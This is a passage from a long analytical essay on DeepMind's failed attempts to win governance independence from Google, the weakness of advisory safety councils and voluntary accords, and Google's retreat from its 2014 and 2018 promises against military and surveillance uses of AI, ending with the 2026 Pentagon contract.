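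A pledge is also less certain than money already received. OpenAI announced $1bn of commitments when it started in 2015, with Hoffman among the backers, but later disclosed that its non-profit had raised only about $135m in donations.

DeepMind might have earned its own money from financial trading. It had a project to apply AI to trading, and held exploratory talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. Google would have owned any profits, but they would have weakened Google's argument that DeepMind cost too much to become independent. People familiar with the project later said that staff were surprised when Hassabis didn't make it a priority, and it eventually disbanded. Although he wanted independence, he apparently wasn't willing to spend much of his researchers' time on trading to get it.

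### A company without shareholders

In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders told their staff that it would become a "global interest company". British law has no such category. Legally, it would have been a company limited by guarantee, a form that many British charities and clubs use. Such a company has no shares, so nobody can buy or sell it. Instead it has members, who promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails, and who usually elect the directors. DeepMind's version would have paid no dividends, and a charter would have bound it to its mission.

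The founders thought no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Their proposal would have addressed this worry much better than the 2014 contract or the 3-3-3 board, because Google's power over DeepMind came from owning its shares, and the new company would have none. British law doesn't allow a company with shares to become one limited by guarantee, so Google would have had to transfer the staff and technology to a new company, a step it couldn't easily have reversed.

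If the members had been the founders and a few friends, a small private group would have controlled AGI, with less outside scrutiny than Google gets from its shareholders and regulators. Members, like shareholders, can usually change a company's rules if they all agree. To protect the public from the members as well as from Google, the charter would have needed someone else, such as a regulator or an outside trustee, who could go to court to enforce it.

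Business Insider reported in September 2021 that Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind and received an exclusive licence to its technology, subject to ethical limits. Google could still have used the technology for most purposes, but without ownership it would have had no right to decide what the researchers worked on, merge them with another team or replace their boss. Google did the first two in 2023.

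The agreement fell through within days. DeepMind's leaders had told the staff about it before it was final, perhaps hoping to make it embarrassing for Google to back out. If so, they underestimated how much embarrassment Google would accept. Several hundred employees also saw Google cancel a promise of independence in less than a week, which probably made the next promise harder to believe.

Google was also less dependent on DeepMind than either side realised. That same month, researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere in the company published the transformer, the neural network design on which nearly all large language models have since relied. DeepMind, which was trying to leave Google, had the famous victories at Go, but the transformer was the invention that mattered most commercially.

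### Fifteen billion over ten years

New terms in 2018 included $15bn over ten years, an average of $1.5bn a year, which is more than twice what DeepMind lost in 2019. A guarantee that long would have removed Google's easiest way of putting pressure on DeepMind, which was to threaten to cut the next year's budget.

These terms also fell through. Even if both sides had signed, the money might not have kept DeepMind independent for ten years, because training the most capable models soon became far more expensive than anybody had planned for. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026), Google plans to invest up to $40bn in Anthropic, one of its competitors. With a fixed $15bn, DeepMind would probably have gone back to Alphabet for more within a few years, and Alphabet could have asked for control in return.

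Throughout Project Mario, the founders' wish to be independent of Google conflicted with their wish for more computing power than almost anyone except a company like Google could afford. They could have had independence with a smaller laboratory, but Hassabis consistently chose a large one that answered to its funder. That choice was defensible if he was right that only a leading laboratory can influence how AGI turns out. However, it meant that every draft of the agreement relied on Google's goodwill.

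### Suleyman leaves and the talks end

Suleyman went on leave in August 2019, which DeepMind described at the time as a break after ten hectic years. In January 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind had hired an outside lawyer to investigate complaints that he bullied staff, and had taken away most of his management duties before he moved to Google. Suleyman said he had accepted feedback that he "drove people too hard", and apologised.

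With Suleyman's departure, the talks lost the founder who had pushed hardest for a board. *Book review* expresses doubt that he had the political skills for the role he wanted. Hassabis and Legg continued the talks without him for more than a year and a half, so his departure alone didn't end them.

Alphabet's change of leadership in December 2019 probably mattered more. Page and Brin stopped running the company, and Pichai became its chief executive as well as Google's. Until then, DeepMind's founders could hope that Page, who had bought DeepMind and took AGI seriously, would overrule Pichai. Afterwards they were asking Pichai himself for independence, which he had objected to in 2016.

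According to the *Wall Street Journal* text excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that the effort to negotiate a more autonomous structure was over. Google's reason was that a non-profit structure made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show that its parent group had also written off £1.1bn of DeepMind's debts.

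Google chose to keep control of DeepMind. It had spent billions on the laboratory, so the objection that it would want a return is fair, but an exclusive licence could have given it one without ownership. Page and Brin also held a majority of Alphabet's votes, so nobody could have forced them to put money first.

Google offered DeepMind review by its Advanced Technology Review Council instead of independence. The council was reportedly Google's highest review board, and most of its members were senior Google executives. DeepMind's founders thought no single company should control AGI, so this was close to the opposite of what they had asked for. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the company had "operational autonomy" and Alphabet's full support.

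A council of executives has some value, because Google's managers can turn down business on ethical grounds. In 2018, Google decided not to sell a general facial recognition service until it had worked out the policy questions. But the executives review existing technology, while the board in the 2014 agreement was to take control of a technology that didn't exist yet. They also can't restrain Google once its leaders have made up their minds, since they are those leaders or work for them.

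The founders had their best chance to get an enforceable board in 2013, before they sold the company. After the sale, they had to persuade Google to give up control it already had.

### Hassabis's case against boards

Hassabis now thinks the years of negotiation were based on a mistaken idea of where safety comes from. He argues that a board may fail in a crisis, that people who set rules early get them wrong, and that bargaining for safeguards destroys the trust that safety depends on. He would rather take part in the decisions and have the trust of the people who make them.

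He is probably right that a board would be of limited use in an emergency. Its members might meet four times a year, know only what managers tell them, and have a few hours to decide about a system they barely understand. But most safety decisions come much earlier, when a board can decide which tests a model must pass and who may switch it off without asking permission. A single trusted person can also fail in a crisis, and then nobody has the authority to correct him.

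The 2014 agreement illustrates Hassabis's point about early rules well, because it gave the board no control until AGI existed, which now looks too late. Nobody in 2014 could have set the right threshold. But this is an argument for having a board, because a group that meets regularly can revise a threshold that a contract would leave fixed. Hassabis's objection applies most strongly to the global interest company's charter and barely applies to the 3-3-3 board, whose members could have used their judgment.

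His best argument is about trust. For six years Google's executives dealt with a laboratory whose leaders were trying to get away from them, and each draft made both sides imagine how the other might cheat. Two years after the talks ended, Google merged its two AI groups to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*) and put Hassabis in charge. It would hardly have given that job to someone still negotiating an exit. The job gave him a say over all of Google's AI, which is arguably more influence than three of nine votes on one laboratory's board.

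Google made that promotion partly because it needed someone to lead its response to ChatGPT. Trust between two executives protects everyone else only as long as both want the right thing, and people write safeguards down in case the two disagree.

States that don't trust each other can also agree on safeguards. *Book review* disputes the view that rivalry with China made it almost impossible to stop a race among American companies. The reviewer points out that countries have made nuclear treaties even when they were more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. Those treaties included inspections because neither side would take the other's word. If Hassabis's theory were right, negotiating these treaties should have made things worse.

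According to Mallaby, Brin's objection was instead that outsiders on a board would serve their own reputations. They may reject too many systems, because they will be blamed for approving one that later does harm but rarely criticized for blocking a useful one. They may also resign in public protest when staying would do more good.

Outsiders do have reputations to protect, but everybody on a board has interests. Executives have salaries, shares and a rival to beat, which push them to say yes too often. An outsider who fears being remembered for approving a disaster has a motive that fits the public's interest. Musk and Hoffman, the outsiders who harmed DeepMind most, were backing a competitor rather than protecting their reputations. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule would have dealt with that better than a ban on outsiders.

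### Two boards that collapsed

Mallaby supports Hassabis's view with two cases. On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of its AI, and planned four meetings that year. One of the eight was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than two thousand employees signed a petition to remove her over her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

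The council shows that a company can choose members badly and give up quickly. It is weak evidence about boards with power, because it could only have advised Google, and it never did. The member who withdrew gives Brin's view some support, since serving on an unpopular panel is bad for an academic's reputation. But the employees who objected were insiders, and they did more than any outsider to end the council.

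OpenAI's board gives a much stronger reason to doubt that governance works. A non-profit controlled the company, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive even if investors objected. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

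These directors had the legal power that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking for, but it didn't help them. A common explanation is that they lacked information. Helen Toner, one of the four who voted to dismiss Altman, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The directors also explained their decision very poorly, so the staff had little reason to side with them. Better-informed directors might have acted earlier, or made a case that employees could accept.

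That reply is only partly convincing. The staff were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86bn, and a clearer statement might not have outweighed that. The directors had power only while people were willing to work for a company the board controlled. A board that wants to overrule a popular chief executive therefore needs something the staff can't take to a competitor, such as control of the computers, the models or the money.

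DeepMind's researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. If the 3-3-3 board had sided with him against Google, the threat of resignations would probably have given the board more leverage. If the board had tried to stop him, it would probably have ended up like OpenAI's.

### When the influential person leaves

Hassabis's conclusion is also convenient for him. When he had little say over Google's use of AI, he wanted a board with power over it. By the time he told Mallaby that structures didn't matter, he was running Google's AI, and a strong board would have limited him. This doesn't make him wrong, since he learned from a failure that few people have lived through. But people with power are more likely than people without it to find that informal trust works better than formal checks.

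Outsiders also can't easily judge how far to trust Hassabis, because the main account of his character is Mallaby's book, with which he cooperated. The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026), a hostile review, criticises Mallaby for keeping doubts about Hassabis out of the story, with Suleyman as a rare sceptic. It reports that Suleyman was dismayed by how easily Hassabis could dissemble in front of his employees. Suleyman isn't a neutral witness, since he fell out with Hassabis, an old friend, and later ran a competing company, but his complaint is still relevant to a theory of safety that depends on Hassabis's word.

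Suleyman drew a different lesson from the same failure. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) quotes him saying that he and other founders had set up public benefit corporations "to experiment with incentivization structures, governance structures". A public benefit corporation is an American company whose directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit. His was Inflection AI, which he founded with Hoffman and Karén Simonyan. Its legal form did not prevent Microsoft from hiring Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their staff in March 2024.

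The most serious objection to Hassabis's argument is that personal influence ends when the person leaves. On 5 August 2026, Google announced that he would give up day-to-day control of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. In his message to staff, which he and Pichai published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he said he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture" because AGI felt close at hand. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over the models, the research and the Gemini app. In *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Nolan (2026) links the reorganisation to delayed models and a series of departures.

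Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai, who had argued in 2016 that Google couldn't spare its AI. Hassabis will advise as chairman. Engadget notes that DeepMind has not traditionally had a chairman separate from its executives. Earlier proposals had called for a board with real votes, but neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentions a board in his message.

The change may be smaller than it looks. Peers writes in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day, and Hassabis says much the same about the Gemini models. Hassabis also has a title at the parent company and more time to talk to governments. He could end up with more influence over AGI policy but less over the AGI that Google builds.

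But nothing guarantees him either kind. Pichai can ignore his advice. Kavukcuoglu has worked with him for thirteen years, but a successor may not have that history. Pichai told the staff they had to "move fast and with clear purpose". Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Kavukcuoglu asking them for "absolute intention and velocity". If Hassabis thinks a model needs another six months of testing, he will have to persuade two people whose job is to release it.

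Axios also reports that several top researchers, including one of Gemini's leaders, had left for competing laboratories, and that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late partly because of low morale. Hodson had thought that the researchers' loyalty gave Hassabis his real leverage over Google. By 2026 some were leaving one at a time, so Google lost talent without granting any safeguards.

### Councils and auditors

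Google DeepMind now has two internal councils. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes an AGI Safety Council led by Legg, one of the article's four authors. It analyses the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures. It works closely with the Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks research, products and collaborations against Google's AI principles. In April 2025, Lila Ibrahim, then DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its senior director of responsibility, co-led the Responsibility and Safety Council.

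These councils have some advantages over the old ethics board. Google DeepMind has said who leads them, they deal with current models, and their leaders understand the technology well enough to notice when a researcher is glossing over a problem. Legg has also thought about the dangers of AGI longer than almost anyone.

But Dragan and colleagues say that both councils advise and recommend, and don't mention a power to stop anything. All the leaders they name are employees. Legg's council could warn that a model was too dangerous to release, and Pichai could release it anyway. Legg might then resign and, if his contract allowed it, explain why. The threat of resignation would carry weight, but the founders had the same kind of leverage in 2017.

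Outside checks came back in September 2026 through politics. On 29 September, Pichai and the leaders of five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence* lists what each company is supposed to have:

- controls that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
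- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- independent auditors or evaluators who check them from outside
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

In some ways this proposal goes further than Project Mario. It covers all of Google and starts before anyone has built AGI. Competitors have promised the same, so Google loses less by being careful. The committee would get information from auditors as well as the chief executive, which also addresses the most common excuse made for OpenAI's board.

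The accord is voluntary, and the companies can't be sued for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and "all self-regulating", according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). Pichai compared the new processes to the financial controls of large companies. Financial audits work reasonably well because the law requires them, auditors follow agreed standards, and shareholders can sue when the accounts are false. The new processes lack these safeguards, and a company that dislikes its AI auditor's findings can, so far, hire a different auditor.

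Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that might supply the standards. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, citing The Information, reports that it is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and is due to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. It would decide who is qualified to audit AI companies, so the three companies would help set the qualifications for their own auditors. They first wanted the federal government to oversee it, which is closer to what Hassabis proposed in July, but that plan stalled in the Trump administration.

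The companies have at least accepted deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said after a meeting on 3 December that they would form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Alphabet's shareholders elect the directors who could sit on such a committee, and Page and Brin still hold a majority of the votes.

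## What became of the promise on weapons and surveillance?

Google has in practice abandoned the promise. When it bought DeepMind, it accepted that the lab's technology was off limits for military and intelligence purposes. It published a narrower promise in 2018 and withdrew it in 2025. Hassabis co-signed the post announcing the withdrawal, and he denies that he compromised. Google now sells Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of AI models, to the American military, including for classified work.

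Outsiders can track what happened to this condition much more easily than what happened to the ethics board, because Google published its policies and reporters have obtained parts of its contracts.

### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Google had a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking Pichai to cancel the contract, and that dozens resigned the following month. On 1 June Google said it would let the contract expire in March 2019.

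Google did not break with the Pentagon, though. According to The Intercept (2019), senior executive Kent Walker told staff that Google was still exploring military work in areas such as cybersecurity and health care. He added that Google's internal ethics review had approved the contractor taking over Maven, which suggests that Google was not cutting every tie with the project.

The condition DeepMind's founders negotiated didn't apply to the rest of Google. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Maven used DeepMind's technology, so Google may have kept its word to them.

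The principles that Google published on 7 June 2018 did. They set out seven aims and then four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people
- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

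Google called these principles "concrete standards", but the exclusions were looser than they sounded. The rule on weapons arguably didn't cover a language model that helps somebody choose a bombing target, because the model's main purpose isn't to injure people. Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who had helped write an open letter against Maven, objected to the rule on surveillance because countries dispute the norms on espionage and drone surveillance, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*. Google also said it would keep working with the military on training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

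The 2014 condition had been stricter than the principles about military use of DeepMind's technology, since it apparently ruled out even search and rescue. TIME reports that the principles soon replaced the ethics board as the check on how Google used that technology. If they also replaced the military condition, DeepMind's researchers were left with a partial ban instead of a near-total one.

### The pledge against autonomous weapons

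Six weeks after Google published its principles, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*. Suleyman had also signed an appeal to the United Nations on them the year before, Fortune (2018) reports. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pledge, listed Google DeepMind, but not its parent company, among the organisations that signed.

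The signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) defines them as weapons that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. The definition leaves out drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons, so someone could sign the pledge and still work on Maven.

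Within that narrow area, the pledge is strict. It forbids support as well as participation and makes no exception for large benefits. The founders also made the pledge publicly, so Google couldn't release them from it.

### What DeepMind's staff asked for in 2024

After the 2023 merger, Google's cloud business sold governments AI developed inside DeepMind along with its other services. In April 2024 TIME revealed that Google had a direct contract with Israel's Ministry of Defense. The contract was part of Project Nimbus, a $1.2bn cloud computing deal with Israel.

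On 16 May nearly 200 people at DeepMind, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter to their leaders. They said it wasn't about the politics of any particular conflict, and that any involvement with the military or weapons manufacturers went against Google's principles. TIME, which obtained a copy, reports that they asked DeepMind's leaders to do three things:

- investigate claims that militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google's cloud
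- cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology
- set up a new body to keep military customers from using it in future

Lila Ibrahim, then the chief operating officer, replied at a staff meeting in June. She said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of service. This didn't answer the letter, because the staff were asking about customers who might put general-purpose technology to military use, and Ibrahim talked mostly about what DeepMind itself would build. Google's terms forbid using its products for violence, but several employees told TIME that, for privacy reasons, the company could see little of what government customers did.

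A Google spokesperson said that Nimbus was for Israeli government ministries and was not directed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Four people with knowledge of the matter said that by August Google had met none of the three requests.

In the passages TIME quotes, the staff appealed to the 2018 principles. The 2014 condition would have supported their case better because it banned military use, whereas Google could answer that the principles didn't rule out military customers. But few of the signatories can have seen the condition's wording. One employee had told TIME that spring that DeepMind might once have been unhappy to do military work, but "this isn't really our decision any more".

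### What the 2025 revision removed

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole list of applications it would not pursue, as Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. Hassabis and James Manyika explained the new principles the same day in Google's post *Responsible AI*.

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them | No exclusion |
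| Surveillance | None that violates accepted norms | No exclusion |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Work will "stay consistent with" them |
| Risk of harm | Benefits must substantially outweigh it | The same test |
| Oversight | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight", with due diligence and feedback |

Hassabis and Manyika gave three main reasons. AI had grown from a niche research topic into something billions of people used and countless organisations built on. Governments and international bodies, including the G7, had published shared frameworks for developing it safely. And there was a global competition for leadership in AI. They thought democracies should win it, and that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together to support national security.

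They didn't mention weapons or surveillance, or tell readers that the list had been removed. The argument about shared frameworks is also irrelevant, because those frameworks mostly deal with managing risk, and a company can follow them and still refuse to build weapons.

Hassabis was more direct with reporters. According to *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (Axios, 2025), he said that language models had become a commodity and that "Western democratic values are under threat". He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons but said some countries were building them.

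In an April interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military use for the chance to build AGI. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis replied. He said Google's principles had not changed, because the fundamental one had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

The 2018 text included that test too, but Google also had a list of things it wouldn't do however large the benefits seemed. Now that the list is gone, a weapons project only has to pass the test, and Google's own executives decide whether it does.

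### Gemini at the Pentagon

Google's military work grew quickly after the revision. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave all defence personnel access to a Gemini chatbot. In March 2026 Google supplied Gemini agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, to a workforce of three million. The chatbot and the agents were both for unclassified work.

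The argument over classified work had begun by then. In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without contractual guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. More than 900 Google employees publicly asked their company to support Anthropic's limits, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*.

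Google signed a classified deal with the Pentagon on 27 April for "any lawful governmental purpose". Earlier that day, more than 600 employees had sent Pichai a letter opposing it. Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reports that managers had repeatedly told staff Google wouldn't give in, and that staff learned of the deal from the news.

Under the contract, Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Google gets no right to veto lawful government decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, pointed out that "should not" creates no obligation the company could enforce. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, added that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily require a person to be involved between the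 selection of a target and the firing. The Decoder reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI said it had kept full control of its own.

The contract's language is also limited to "domestic" surveillance, meaning surveillance inside the United States, so it doesn't cover DeepMind's own staff in London. The 2018 exclusion applied to surveillance anywhere in the world.

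Google describes the work in milder terms. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that it included logistics, cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and vehicle fleet maintenance, and that Google still agreed AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without human oversight. Most of the work may be like this, but nobody outside can check what happens on classified networks, and Google itself may not know. The employees who wrote to Pichai had made this their main argument.

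### Staff who left

Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, resigned in June. He had written a 25-page proposal and sent it to Hassabis. It set out contract language and oversight arrangements that he thought Google could offer the Pentagon instead. In Transformer he called Google DeepMind an experiment in responsible corporate governance that had "finally failed". A Google director also left that month over the military contracts, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*).

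Two more researchers followed in October. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that Andreas Kirsch thought current models weren't robust enough for military use and that Google could barely monitor them after delivery. Sofia Liguori had joined in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped working the day after Google announced the classified deal, took sick leave and holiday, and later resigned with a letter urging colleagues to "stay human". Google replied that staff have channels for raising ethical concerns and that it forbids retaliation.

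Unlike the protests of 2018, these failed. About 4,000 people had signed the Maven petition, compared with 600 for the letter in April 2026, although Google now employed far more people. Google had also become less tolerant of protest, and in 2024 it fired more than two dozen employees who had demonstrated against Nimbus. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic may have mattered as much as either factor, since by 2026 a company that refused military work could expect the government to punish it, rather than just losing a contract as in 2018.

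### A broken promise or a justified change

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, called the 2025 revision a broken promise in the headline of its *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Hassabis sees the change as a reasonable response to a more dangerous world in which almost anyone can get a capable model.

He has a good case against keeping the 2014 condition unchanged. The founders asked for it when few armies had any use for DeepMind's technology. Taken literally, it would stop DeepMind from helping a democratic country's armed forces defend their computers against attack. Meta and OpenAI had also relaxed their limits on military use in 2024, so a refusal by Google would not have kept AI out of the Pentagon.

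His reasons don't support what Google did. He told Perrigo that DeepMind's specialised work should be in areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help. But the 2018 principles already allowed cybersecurity work for the military and did not prevent research on defending against biological attacks. Google could have done both and still refused to build weapons.

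The argument that models are a commodity is weaker still. If the Pentagon can get an equally good model elsewhere, Google could refuse without harming anyone's security. If Gemini is better than the alternatives, it isn't a commodity, and Google's decision to supply it makes a difference. Adjusting safety filters at one customer's request also looks more like specialised work than the sale of a standard product.

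I think the spread of AI justified reopening the 2014 condition, but it didn't justify replacing it with a contract that allowed any lawful purpose and included no veto. Google could have continued to exclude weapons, allowed defensive work, and told the public what it was changing and why.

The pledge on autonomous weapons is different because Hassabis says he hasn't changed his mind about it. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has put Gemini into such a weapon, but it hasn't ruled out building fully autonomous ones. If it used Gemini in one, Google DeepMind would be supporting a kind of weapon it had promised not to support, and under this contract Google might never find out.

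### Whether Google breached the contract

Outsiders can't tell whether Google also broke a legal promise, because neither side has published the 2014 wording. Transformer quotes Hassabis's version, that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". One TIME article says the promise covered military or surveillance purposes, and another says military or weapons purposes. All three versions rule out military use, which would include a chatbot that helps the Pentagon schedule truck repairs. They differ over civilian agencies. For example, only the version that mentions surveillance clearly covers police use of AI to watch the public.

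Even a court that had the clause's exact wording would have to decide whether Gemini, a product of the merged laboratory, comes "out of DeepMind". The clause might also have had an expiry date, or the parties might have agreed to change it. Hassabis was one of the founders who obtained the promise, so his support for the new policy could mean that he released Google from the promise, at least on his own behalf.

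In April 2025, Perrigo asked Hassabis explicitly about a contract. Hassabis didn't dispute that one had existed or claim that it had expired. He said "we've updated things recently", which could refer to the contract but more probably meant the published principles, since he went on to talk about those.
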